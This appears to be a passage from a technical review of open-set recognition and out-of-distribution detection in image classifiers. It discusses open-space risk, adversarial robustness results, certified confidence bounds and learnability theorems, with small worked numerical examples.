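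The experiments test resistance to adversarial images, not rejection of unknown classes. Across six attacks with full access to the network, average accuracy on MNIST was 91.8% with tents and 76.8% with adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 73.5% and 41.8%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85.3%, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network.

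Part of the gain is open to doubt because attackers with full access should do at least as much damage as attackers who prepare images on another network, but here they did less. Under one simple attack, accuracy on MNIST was 87.6% with full access and 73.9% with images prepared on the other network. Two stronger attacks showed the same reversal. A tent has zero slope outside its active range, so attacks that follow the slope may stall even when damaging images exist. Whatever the explanation, these results are weak evidence that lower open-space risk caused the improvement, and they do not show whether tents help to reject unknown classes.

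### A definition that leaves out distant points

Jang and Kim change the definition of open space instead of the network's response. They train a separate small network for each class, which outputs a sigmoid score near 1 for that class and near 0 for all others. Under their definition, which doesn't use distance, a point is in open space if it scores above a basic threshold but more than a set margin below the lowest-scoring training sample of the class.

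Suppose the training samples of a class score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the basic threshold is 0.5 and the margin is 0.05. Open space is then the points that score between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the acceptance threshold to 0.75 removes all of it, which is essentially the theorem that the risk can be zero. A fooling image that scores 0.999 is not in open space, however far it lies from the training samples.

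Jang and Kim justify the change by arguing that a probability that falls with distance in all directions is realistic for only a few shallow models. Their score is "directional". Within a region where the network is linear, it falls as a point moves against the weight vector and rises towards 1 as the point moves along it. If the region extends without end in that direction, so does the accepted region. The theorem is correct for their definition, but it does not protect against distant points with high scores.

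The method's test results do not depend on the theorem. On handwritten characters, it had a higher F-measure than OpenMax and three other methods as the share of unknown classes grew. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than the softmax-based methods when there were few unknown classes. The extra layers for each class can draw more flexible boundaries than a single linear layer, which may explain the gains without reference to open-space risk.

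### Inputs far from the training data

A bound on the accepted region in feature space does not determine which inputs map into that region. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) addresses this question. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, in each one. For any input x, the scaled input tx eventually stays in a single region as t grows, and every logit there has the form t · (slope) + (constant). Under mild conditions, for almost every x, one class has the largest slope, and its probability approaches 1 as t grows.

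For example, let two logits in the last region be 0.02t + 3 and 0.01t + 5. At t = 100, the second class leads with a probability of 0.73. At t = 1,000, the logits are 23 and 15, and the first class has a probability of 0.9997. Confidence rises even though the input has only moved further from all the training data.

The feature norm also grows without limit along the path unless the features stop changing, so a minimum norm threshold accepts the distant input. A maximum threshold eventually rejects it, so the upper limit helps in input space too.

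The theorem is less of a concern for photographs because pixel values have a maximum, which most images reach after a little brightening. The theorem does not describe what happens within the valid range. But networks can also assign high confidence to meaningless inputs within that range, as they do with fooling images, 15,000 of which Bendale and Boult used to test OpenMax.

### Detectors with certificates

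Meinke and Hein proposed a remedy for distant inputs in 2020. Their method models the density of known inputs, p_in(x), and a second density for outliers, p_out(x), and lets the predicted probabilities approach 1/K where the outlier density dominates. If q is the ratio of the two densities, including their weights in the mixture, the top probability cannot exceed

(q + 1/K) / (q + 1)

With ten classes and q = 0.01, the limit on confidence is 0.109, whatever the neural network computes. If the outlier density is wider than the density of known inputs, q approaches zero far from the training data, and the network's confidence has to fall. This guarantee is close to that of a CAP model, but it holds for the input itself.

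The same year, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein certified a different property, that confidence stays low on every image that differs from a given outlier by at most a small amount per pixel. They used interval bounds, which carry a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. For example, if a unit computes twice its first input minus its second, and those inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the logits, and therefore an upper limit on confidence. In 2022, the same three researchers combined a certified detector with an ordinary classifier to avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

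One could also use interval bounds on the feature norm to certify that all small changes to a negative image leave its norm below τ. The Objectosphere loss would then have a guarantee around each certified negative, which its 2018 theorems do not provide. But such certificates cover only the neighbourhoods around the images checked. An image of an unfamiliar dog breed is usually outside all of these neighbourhoods, and it is not far from the known images under the density model either.

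### What known samples cannot settle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues examine whether any algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs from known samples alone. They require the algorithm's error to approach the best possible as the training set grows, for every distribution of unknown inputs under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can meet this requirement in several general settings, including ones where known and unknown inputs overlap.

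Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are unknown. In one world, the unknown inputs lie between 2 and 3, and a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 1 makes no errors. In another world, they lie between 0.5 and 0.75, and the same detector accepts all of them, for an error rate of 0.5. Rejecting that interval would reduce the error rate to 0.125, but would raise it from 0 to 0.125 in the first world. The known training samples are identical in both worlds, so no amount of them can show which detector is better.

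Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for distributions that do not overlap, when the classifiers have limited capacity and there are infinitely many possible inputs. They identify other conditions that make learning possible, such as having finitely many possible inputs and a rich enough family of classifiers.

Negative samples supply some of the missing information. In the example, a few negatives between 0.5 and 0.75 would favour the second detector. But using negatives also requires an assumption about which unknown inputs the system will face. This assumption can be wrong, as it was when networks trained to reject some breeds of dog were given other animals. A norm penalty is one way to use the information in the negatives, but it cannot supply information they lack.

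### Volume and the inputs that arrive

The most serious objection to open-space risk is that volume poorly predicts which inputs a system will receive. The integral weights all of feature space equally, including vast regions that contain no photograph's features. In the 2018 digit experiment, the Objectosphere network could reject nearly all Devanagari characters and still recognise most digits, even though a softmax threshold accepts an unbounded region of its feature space.

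An image of an unknown dog breed can produce a feature vector within r of a known breed's, which places it outside open space. A detector with zero open-space risk may therefore accept every such image. Bendale and Boult expect OpenMax to miss unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, and a proof about distant regions does not rule out these errors.

One can repair the definition by weighting each point by how likely an unknown input is to land there. If f is 1 wherever the system accepts, the integral of f under this weighting is the false positive rate. But nobody knows the weighting in advance, so the repaired risk no longer provides a guarantee without unknown images. It has to be estimated from test images, which are difficult to choose.

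Volume was also a poor guide to detection performance in one direct comparison. Bendale and Boult trained a 1-vs-set machine, which was designed to reduce open-space risk, on the logits of their ImageNet network. It reached an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax. This does not discredit the theory, since the slab that the 1-vs-set machine uses to bound a class is a crude shape and the two methods differ in other ways.

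Bounding the accepted region matters more when the inputs are not a sample of ordinary images. An attacker can search for any accepted point, however unlikely, and a faulty sensor can produce values that no test set contains. An unbounded accepted region is a weakness in those cases, and an upper limit on the feature norm is an easy precaution against very long feature vectors. An attacker can still look for an image whose features lie within the accepted range, so tests with adversarial images are still needed. For ordinary unknown objects, the false positive rate on held-out classes is a better basis than a bound for choosing a detector.
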